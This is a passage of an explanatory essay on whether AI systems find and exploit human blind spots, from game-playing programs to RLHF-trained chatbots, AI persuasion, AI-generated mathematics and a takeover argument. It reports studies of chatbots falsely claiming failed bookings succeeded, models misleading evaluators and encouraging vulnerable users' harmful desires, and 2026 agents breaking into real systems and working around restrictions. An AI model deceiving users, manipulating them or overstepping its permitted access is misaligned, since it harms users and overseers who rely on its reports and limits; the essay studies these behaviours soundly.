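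In these experiments, the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each wrote a program to play Hanabi rather than playing it directly. Each model tested its program with a copy of that program and revised it for up to two hours, aiming for it to play well with partners it had never met. These programs were weaker with their own copies than the self-play agents but far better with the guide-following bot. For the last row, the researchers trained a neural network by self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same actions as a language model's program. It kept nearly all the strength of self-play and had the best scores with both kinds of human-like partner. The method is similar to piKL, which *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) had already applied to Hanabi using a network that imitated human games.

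The language models' programs also worked well with unfamiliar partners in a harder version of Overcooked. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with themselves and 36 with agents from another run, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 198 and 191. Programs written by different companies' models also cooperated well. This ability is recent; Chirra and colleagues note that an earlier 2026 study, using models such as GPT-5.2, found poor coordination even in simple tasks.

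These language models weren't trained on recorded games for the experiments, but they had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which probably gives them a shared idea of what an action or a hint would naturally mean. The experiments therefore don't show that a capable enough system can cooperate without human data. Memory of the particular test seems a less likely explanation for their cooperation, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens and the programs also did well in two new ones.

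Greater capability did not make the models cooperative by default, either. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for programs that would score as high as possible when paired with a copy of themselves, the more capable models got higher scores, but their scores also fell further when their programs were paired with an unfamiliar one. The more capable models did better with unfamiliar partners when the researchers asked for programs that could work with them. All the partners in these experiments were programs, and the researchers warn against treating the results as evidence of effective cooperation with people in the real world.

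### Strong engines with weak partners

Chess becomes partly cooperative when a strong player and a weak one share a side. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied a version in which a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it. The partners can't consult each other. The weak partner on each team was the version of Maia that imitates players rated around 1100.

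The strong partner now has to leave positions that the weak one can handle. Suppose a sharp move gives an 80% chance of winning if the strong partner plays next but only 40% if Maia does, while a simple move gives 70% and 66%. The sharp move averages 60% and the simple one 68%. One of the researchers' programs, the expector, calculates averages like these over the next two moves, using Maia to predict the weak players' moves and a strong engine to evaluate the resulting positions. A second program adds search to Maia.

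| Strong partner | Score against a team of Leela and Maia | Score against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 14% |
| Maia with search | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 0% |

Maia with search lost almost every ordinary game to Leela but was a better partner. A team of two Maias lost badly (last row), so resembling the weak partner isn't enough. The strong partner has to play well and take its partner's limits into account.

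All the weak players were programs, but Hikaru Nakamura has described doing the same thing with people. In a chess variant called hand and brain, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses the move. Nakamura said he often names a piece that isn't objectively best because it suits a weaker partner.

### Three reasons to learn from people

In driving, Overcooked and Hanabi, a program should follow human conventions because it has to coordinate with partners who follow them. No amount of extra self-play will make up for choosing the wrong side of the road. This reason would not apply if all the program's partners were copies of itself.

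Human games can also help a program explore. The strategy game StarCraft II allows so many possible actions that a program trying them at random would rarely find a good plan. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, began by imitating people, and its training penalised it for moving too far from human play. Jacob and colleagues quote its developers' reason, "to aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". Two-player StarCraft is zero-sum, so AlphaStar had no partner whose conventions it needed to share.

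Where human data is used to guide exploration, other methods can replace it. Diplomacy often has more than 10^20 possible actions per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which a random choice would find one of the two decisive actions about once in a million tries. Their system, DORA, solved this problem by trying small changes to actions that already looked good, and it learned to beat top players at the two-player version of the game without any human examples.

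The remaining reason is to predict what people will do, which doesn't require a program to behave like them. Cicero and Diplodocus follow human habits more closely when predicting others than when choosing their own orders. Search can also improve the predictions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding search made Maia less accurate, but Jacob and colleagues got the opposite result by giving more weight to Maia's own probabilities. Searching only 50 positions raised accuracy on players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%.

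A program can use the same predictions to help people or to exploit them. In the tag-team games, the expector did both, and Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects. One version looked only at the opposing team's next move, so it could set traps but not help its partner, and it scored 62.5%. Another version only tried to help its partner and scored 57%. Traps were probably easier because they have to work only one move ahead, whereas help must still be useful after the opponents reply.

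Setting traps also depends more on knowing the opponent. The Maia-with-search program designed for Maia 1100 scored 56.5% with weak players on both teams, but 41.5% when the researchers replaced those players with Maia 1900. Programs designed for Maia 1900 always scored at least 50% with Maia 1100. Hamade and colleagues suspect that programs built around weak players make riskier moves to exploit them, and that these moves backfire when the opponent spots the trap.

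Matching the skill level was not enough either. When a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength replaced Maia 1100, the expector's score dropped from 66.5% to 44%, because Stockfish makes different mistakes. BRBot, the Diplomacy program most directly designed to exploit human play, had a similar problem because it had learned to exploit a network that makes blunders people usually avoid. Among a varied group of other programs, it scored 18%, while Diplodocus, which expected somewhat better play from people, scored 28% or 29%.

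## Do learning systems exploit human judgement outside board games?

A chess program can practise millions of games against an imitation of a human opponent. Researchers have used the same approach in simple laboratory games. Companies that train chatbots on human ratings do something similar, usually without intending to exploit anyone. Outside chess, it is often harder to tell whether people made an avoidable mistake or just lacked information.

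### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, recorded people playing an ordinary version of a game and fitted a neural network to predict each choice from the earlier ones. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices towards a goal. The adversary learned only from this model, because training it on people directly would have taken far too many games. It then played new people recruited online.

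In the first game, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary secretly decided which squares would pay. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. The model had learned from 484 people. The 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference.

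In simulations against the model, the adversary did this by first rewarding the target often. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing that square. Some simulated players tried the other square, found nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

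These tactics depended on human habits. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time. The same adversary got the model of people to choose the target only 58% of the time, and the adversary trained on the model of people got Q-learning to choose it only 55% of the time.

The result is still weak evidence of a blind spot. Players saw only the reward on the square they chose, so it was sensible to prefer the one that had rewarded them. The 70% figure also measures only how far the adversary could steer people, and the steering did them little harm. Someone who always chose the target would have collected all 25 of its rewards, and someone who chose at random would also have collected 25 on average.

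The second game did produce clear errors. Participants had to press a key when they saw one shape, which appeared in 90% of 350 rounds, and do nothing when they saw another. The adversary could only choose when the rare shape appeared, and it received no information about how a particular person was doing. It learned to spread the rare shapes over the whole task but put more of them near the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, about a quarter more than the average of 9.5 when the order was random. These errors look like slips, since everyone knew the rule.

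The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. If the person sent 10, the adversary received 30 and could return 10 to leave both players with 20.

One adversary tried to earn as much as possible. It made generous repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Playing with 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary tried to equalise both players' total earnings, and it left a smaller gap than either the first adversary or the random partner. So the same method can also be used to treat people fairly.

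The selfish adversary's strategy resembles an ordinary confidence trick. Trusting a partner who has repaid several times is reasonable unless one knows what the partner wants, so such trust isn't clearly a blind spot either.

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries did somewhat worse against people than against the models. In the first game, the model chose the target 76% of the time and people chose it 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also warn that an adversary can push a model into situations that ordinary play never covered, where its predictions may be poor.

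### Training on human approval

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a language model's answers, and another network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. As in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, one network learns to influence a second network that stands in for people.

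Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made answers better or only more convincing. One language model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, while another wrote programs.

The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One had learned from judgements of similar arguments, and the other was a general model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers. Programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more money for correct judgements.

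| Task and reward | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the answers more correct, so people approved of more of them mainly because the wrong ones had become more convincing. The trained model supported wrong choices with invented statistics or selective quotations, and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

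The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which is too much to read carefully in three minutes, so the question-answering results mostly show what happens when people can't check an answer properly. The programming errors are closer to a blind spot, because the students could have written harder tests but usually wrote a few simple ones. But the researchers had noticed this habit in a pilot study and designed the reward to match, so it was not discovered through training.

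Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a bigger problem in the code. During training, the language model received so little of each passage that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the language model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

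Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer language model, had it reason before answering and gave both networks the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. With the newer model but the old shortened passages, accuracy hardly improved, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not have people judge the new answers. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off, but didn't test how much this mattered.

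Wen and colleagues' results still show that people accept more wrong answers when the arguments for them are better. It is much less clear that ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people when it could learn to be right instead. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on whether its answers were correct made it mislead people far less often.

### Flattery and feedback from users

Paid evaluators at least try to judge whether an answer is right, but a chatbot's users may click thumbs up just because they like it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on clicks from users simulated by other language models.

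In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it. After training, the chatbot often falsely reported that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them.

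Even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving appropriate advice to everyone else. The descriptions of these 2% suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but it could also learn to identify such users from other details.

Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the false reports, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training on user feedback.

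All the users were simulated, and the researchers had built in their weaknesses. The experiment therefore shows that training can find a small susceptible group if one exists, but it doesn't show how many people are susceptible. The false booking reports don't exploit a blind spot, because nobody could have told from the conversation that they were false. Encouraging someone's harmful desire is closer to exploiting a blind spot if the person knows better, as Williams and colleagues think many such users would.

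A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model supported users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

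The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training rewards. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

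More recent evidence suggests that human ratings don't simply reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of ratings, including Chatbot Arena's, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. On average, people preferred somewhat more validating answers, but many comparisons showed no difference. The preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such ratings might learn to agree with users partly because users are often right.

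*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which a sycophantic assistant could keep people from correcting their misconceptions during a technical task. This is better evidence of a blind spot than people's liking for praise is, provided that they would have noticed their mistakes with a less agreeable assistant.

### Persuasion by argument

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK had text conversations about politics with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

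Hackenburg and colleagues tried to tailor the arguments to individuals by giving the models details such as a person's initial opinion, age and politics. This increased the persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for open models with only basic chat training, but about 0.6 for models that companies had already trained extensively.

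Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked about as well as the reward model did at its best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from persuasion research, appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their experiences in a long conversation, did worse than that basic instruction. Across the instructions, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

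The reward model's choices added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points it gained. The estimate is rough, but it suggests the reward model also learned something about people that the number of claims doesn't capture. It may simply have learned which claims were most relevant.

The most persuasive models also made more false claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, though, because telling another model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

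In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had strong incentives to persuade. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours on average. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with a conversation about something unrelated to politics.

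| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. Professional Go players improved after studying with stronger programs, but they had years to study, while the debaters had two four-hour sessions.

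Speed explains much of the AI's advantage, which was more like calculating faster in chess than setting traps. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

However, people were poor at judging what they read. The share of false claims barely correlated with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Lack of time may explain much of this, since checking all 37 claims in about 14 minutes would have meant checking one every 23 seconds.

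Hackenburg and colleagues' data could also mean that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a blind spot if they did so even when they could check the arguments. But the data fit other explanations equally well. Each claim may add a little persuasion, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Changing one's mind on a political question also isn't an error in itself, because political questions have no known right answers like those of solved chess endings.

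Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Another experiment let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, and talking to professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach they took from earlier work, so it did not have to find this strategy by trial and error. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

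### Images that mislead networks and slightly sway people

A method designed to mislead machines can also affect people, even if nobody has trained it on human mistakes. An adversarial image is a picture with small pixel changes calculated to make a neural network misclassify it. The network might label a picture of an elephant as a clock, although a person still sees an elephant with a little noise.

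Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether people respond to these changes. They calculated the changes using several networks, then showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People could take as long as they wanted. One version was changed towards the class in question. Depending on the experiment, the other was changed away from that class, changed towards another class, or given a mirrored copy of the first version's changes, which altered the pixels by the same amounts but no longer matched the photograph.

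No pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants chose the version the networks favoured about 54% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even changes of at most 2 had a measurable effect. But this doesn't show a blind spot, because both versions came from the same photograph and neither choice was wrong.

In another experiment, 38 people had to say which of two things each altered photograph showed. The changes were larger, up to 32, and raised the error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points compared with flipped changes. But people had almost no time to look at each photograph, and the changes may also have hidden important details.

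Agreement between people and networks may depend on the question people are asked. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* challenged earlier evidence that people can predict how networks will classify strange images. One network classified a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano. People may also choose "volcano" if the other options look nothing like the picture, so the researchers offered alternatives that share the orange curve, such as a table lamp. Veerabadran and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing two versions of the same photograph. But people normally rely on the object in a picture, and here it gave them no reason to prefer either version. Veerabadran and colleagues say that in ordinary viewing, people respond so strongly to the object that they ignore the changes.

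## Would a general system find strategies that people overlook?

People already use most of the methods that succeeded in these experiments. Confidence tricksters make a few generous repayments first, and debaters try to bring plenty of facts. A general system might instead find methods that nobody has thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, developed terms for this possibility on Arbital, a website he helped to found.

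### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if its strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and if people know too little about how it works to rule out surprises. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. Chess and Go are far too large to search completely, but their rules still limit a player to legal moves. A game between two people in a room is richer still, because a player could also distract or bribe the opponent. Yudkowsky thinks almost all real problems are rich, or could be for all we know, because most things in the world affect many others.

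An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't foresee the strategies it might use, usually because it is smarter than they are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that anyone who could predict every move by Deep Blue could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue.

In the strong form, the agent relies on facts people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise that its strategy was good even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house could have understood running river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not have convinced them, because they didn't know how pressure affects temperature or what electricity can do.

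Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to find strategies that people overlook, partly for a historical reason. People in some centuries have been far ahead of people in others, so it would be odd if ours were the first to know everything that matters. Human psychology also seems likely to hold surprises, because it is complicated and poorly understood. But people understand some domains well enough to identify limits on what any agent could do. For example, even the cleverest agent probably can't turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry.

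The air conditioner took centuries of experiments, so intelligence alone would not have produced it in the 11th century. A general system would likewise have to discover unknown facts about the world before it could use them.

Another claim on Arbital is closer to the idea of a blind spot. An AI could surprise people by searching among strategies that they find hard to search, "while still being dumber or less competent overall". One of Yudkowsky's old examples is an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs through random variation and selection, which was meant to design a clock circuit but arranged the transistors into a radio. It could find this design without understanding electronics because its search wasn't restricted by an engineer's idea of what the parts were for.

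The adversary that beat KataGo is a better-documented case. Ordinary amateurs could beat it, yet it found a much stronger player's blind spot.

### Human text and reinforcement learning

Two kinds of training have opposing effects on whether current general systems find strategies that people overlook. A language model first learns to predict human writing, so it tends to try what a person might have written. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

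Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. The ideal result then follows the same rule as piKL, the algorithm that kept Diplomacy programs close to human play, except that a method's average reward replaces an order's estimated value. As in piKL, a smaller λ lets the model move further from its original behaviour.

Suppose a familiar method solves a problem 20% of the time and an unfamiliar one 80%. The table shows how often the trained model should use the unfamiliar method, depending on how likely the original model was to try it.

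| λ | Originally tried once in 1,000 attempts | Originally tried once in a billion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.02% |
| 0.02 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With a weak enough penalty, training favours the better method, however strange it is. But the rule assumes that training has measured how well each method works, which requires the model to try each one. In a million attempts, the model would have about a 0.1% chance of trying the one-in-a-billion method even once. Reinforcement learning is therefore much better at promoting a method that people rarely use than at finding one that a model trained on human writing would almost never try.

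A strange plan can also consist of ordinary steps, none of which is improbable on its own. If a plan has nine steps and the model takes each with probability 10%, it will complete the whole plan by chance about once in a billion attempts. If the model is rewarded for each useful step, it can learn the steps one at a time.

Some of the experiments described earlier measured a pull towards human behaviour or away from it. Language models wrote Hanabi programs that suited human-like partners, presumably because the models had learned from human writing. Self-play moved Diplomacy agents away from the human games they had started from, and when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing simple tests, its faulty programs became harder to read. None of these experiments measured how often reinforcement learning leads to a useful strategy that people would not have considered.

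### Multiplying faster than seemed possible

Mathematics is a good place to look for strategies that people overlook, because a program can work on it without a laboratory and a proof checker such as Lean can test whether its arguments are valid. People could therefore confirm that a strategy had worked even if they didn't understand it.

People have overlooked simple methods in mathematics. According to Communications of the ACM, Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the leading mathematicians of the 20th century, challenged a seminar in 1960 to prove that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a way to do it in about n^1.58 steps.

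To multiply 23 by 41, the school method needs four small products, but Karatsuba's needs only three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting the first two from the last gives 14, the number of tens, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. Applying the trick repeatedly to shorter pieces saves many multiplications on long numbers. The mathematician David Harvey told the magazine that the trick "seems so simple once you see it", yet nobody before Karatsuba had noticed it.

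In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that two n-digit numbers could be multiplied in about n log n steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved this in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Science News reported in *Mathematicians may have found the fastest way to multiply huge numbers* that their method could be the fastest possible. Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note that experts had widely believed n log n to be the limit.

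On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that runs faster than experts thought possible. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its running time as n times log n raised to a power just below 1, with about a dozen 9s after the decimal point. Even for numbers with a billion digits, that lowers the formula's value by far less than one part in a billion. The algorithm has no practical advantage, but it shows that experts were wrong about how fast such an algorithm could be.

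### Three products for the price of one

The 2026 work on matrix multiplication made a bigger difference, and people have since explained much of it. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power for which some method can multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^ω operations. The ordinary method takes about n³. The product has n² entries, so ω can't be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

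In 1969 Strassen multiplied matrices divided into four blocks using seven block products instead of eight, which gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Later researchers combined more elaborate identities, and from 1990 they refined a starting point found by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives the two latest records from this approach as 2.371339 and 2.371177. OpenAI's proof of 2 October lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, using what Aaronson calls "a completely different approach".

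The new proof starts from polynomials. Suppose we want to multiply f = 1 + 2x by both g = 3 + x and h = 4 + x. We can put g and h far apart in one longer polynomial and multiply only once:

f · (g + x⁵h) = 3 + 7x + 2x² + 4x⁵ + 9x⁶ + 2x⁷

The first three terms give fg and the last three give fh. Nothing gained so far, because the longer polynomial costs more to multiply. But the terms in x³ and x⁴ are missing, and the proof uses this gap. It adds a third polynomial q, with three coefficients, multiplied by a very small number ε:

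f · (g + εx²q + x⁵h)

The x³ and x⁴ terms now contain only the two middle coefficients of fq, multiplied by ε. Dividing by ε recovers them exactly. The other coefficients of fq also appear in the results for fg and fh, but they are multiplied by ε too, so the error disappears as ε shrinks to zero.

Savings on polynomials can carry over to matrices because multiplying a single number by a list of numbers is the simplest case of both. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, show that this three-for-one step and a few others combine to give 9/4 and can't give anything lower.

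Any expert could easily follow the example above, so this part of the proof was overlooked rather than incomprehensible. Most of the proof's other ingredients came from people. Researchers had used errors that shrink to zero since about 1979, and the proof works within a theory that Strassen published in 1988. Amanov and colleagues still credit the proof with new ideas. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) explain the result with a variant of a tool from Coppersmith and Winograd's own 1990 paper.

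Pass also found an explicit algorithm, whereas OpenAI's argument had shown only that one must exist. All three papers appeared within six weeks of the release. Perhaps the established method had kept researchers from looking elsewhere, as a familiar checkmate keeps chess experts from seeing a shorter one. But a simpler explanation fits the evidence equally well, namely that the program tried more ideas than the field's few specialists had time for.

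On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, not 2, and a Lean formalisation of that statement. Maier (2026) describes the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a faster algorithm existed, it could be used to compress networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated compression would make the networks smaller than another new proof allows, which is a contradiction. The argument is 111 pages long and relies on further papers, so it is much harder to take in than the gap trick. Researchers who expected the answer to be 2 also had little reason to look for it.

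### Alien ideas and bad explanations

Another result in the October release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can get closer to the best answer than a standard technique does, unless a large class of apparently hard problems is easy. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, sent her first impressions to Aaronson, her husband. She wrote that the proof was based on "some alien craziness", a strange recursive construction, rather than on either of the codes she named as familiar.

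Moshkovitz also complained that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited irrelevant work and scattered its main claims over many pages. A poor explanation can make an ordinary idea look alien, and she had seen the paper for only a day. Go commentators were just as baffled when AlphaGo played move 37. Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. If so, the program used an approach that people would have avoided, but they might have reached the same result another way.

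The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is closer to strong uncontainability. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, released it in November as a Lean file reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. People can know that such a proof works long before they understand why. But its length doesn't mean the ideas are foreign, because a formal proof spells out many steps that mathematicians would leave out.

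Some of the October results contradicted what experts believed. Aaronson says that most experts expected the opposite answer to a question he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, about which operations a quantum computer can carry out quickly with the right outside help. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain problems take to solve, is false. Other results confirmed what nearly everyone believed but nobody could prove.

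### What the proofs took from people

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined the ideas behind 38 of the 372 groups of results in the October release. For each group, an AI system picked out up to three main devices and compared them with earlier work. By Xie's labels, ten of the 38 groups contained only new combinations or refinements of known techniques, and the other 28 contained something that looked new or nearly new.

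These verdicts are provisional because AI readings may miss obscure precedents. A device counts as "new" if the comparison found no precedent for it, even if all its parts were old. Xie also chose famous problems, which may have needed more new ideas than the problems he left out. Even so, he did not find a new theory on the scale of the largest human ones.

Many of the proofs apply an established theorem to a problem where nobody seems to have used it before. A 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points helped to settle a question about Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group. The Unique Games proof combines its strange code with existing methods, and one earlier theorem applies to it unchanged. This suggests that people overlook some strategies mainly because of gaps in their knowledge, not because the strategies require an alien way of thinking. A mathematician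 may know only one of the two fields that a proof connects, whereas a language model has read widely in both.

Several of the manuscripts also omitted closely related human work. For a proof about fast-moving charged particles, the published summary of the model's reasoning cited one earlier idea six times, but the paper never cited it. The model evidently had access to that work, so a proof can look more original than it is when its references omit earlier work.

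Experts found the same problem in OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. (The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force.) In Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a committee of five physicists and mathematicians accepted the result but said that the proof does not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. The first formal theorem was also slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. So even when a computer checks a proof, people who understand what the result is supposed to mean are still needed.

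The successes should also be judged against the number of attempts. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce the October release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, so it apparently left most of them unsolved. An earlier OpenAI release contained solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. A method that fails on most problems can still find much that people have missed if it is cheap enough to try on thousands.

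### Agents that surprised their developers

AI agents also took actions in 2026 that their developers had not foreseen. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic (2026) described four cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during tests in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that they were not. In October, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also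 taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Human attackers also break into systems and coordinate on message boards, so people already knew of these methods, even though their use in these tests was unexpected. Hundreds of agents working together without anyone having arranged it was probably the least familiar part.

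## Does the lesson of chess carry over to a contest with a general system?

The Leela odds bots can beat strong players from positions that an ordinary engine would evaluate as lost, partly by making human mistakes more likely. A general system in conflict with people might also start with far fewer resources than its opponents. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would win. A review in Lawfare lists whether it would win as one of three questions the book does not settle.

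An argument from the odds games to a victory in the wider world needs four premises:

1. People make predictable mistakes in the domain where the contest takes place.
2. The system can learn what those mistakes are.
3. It can steer events towards situations where the mistakes matter.
4. What it gains from them outweighs its disadvantages in resources.

All four conditions hold in fast handicap chess, as long as the handicap isn't too large. If one fails elsewhere, a system couldn't win just by exploiting blind spots, although it might still win by being stronger overall.

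### Mistakes that people share

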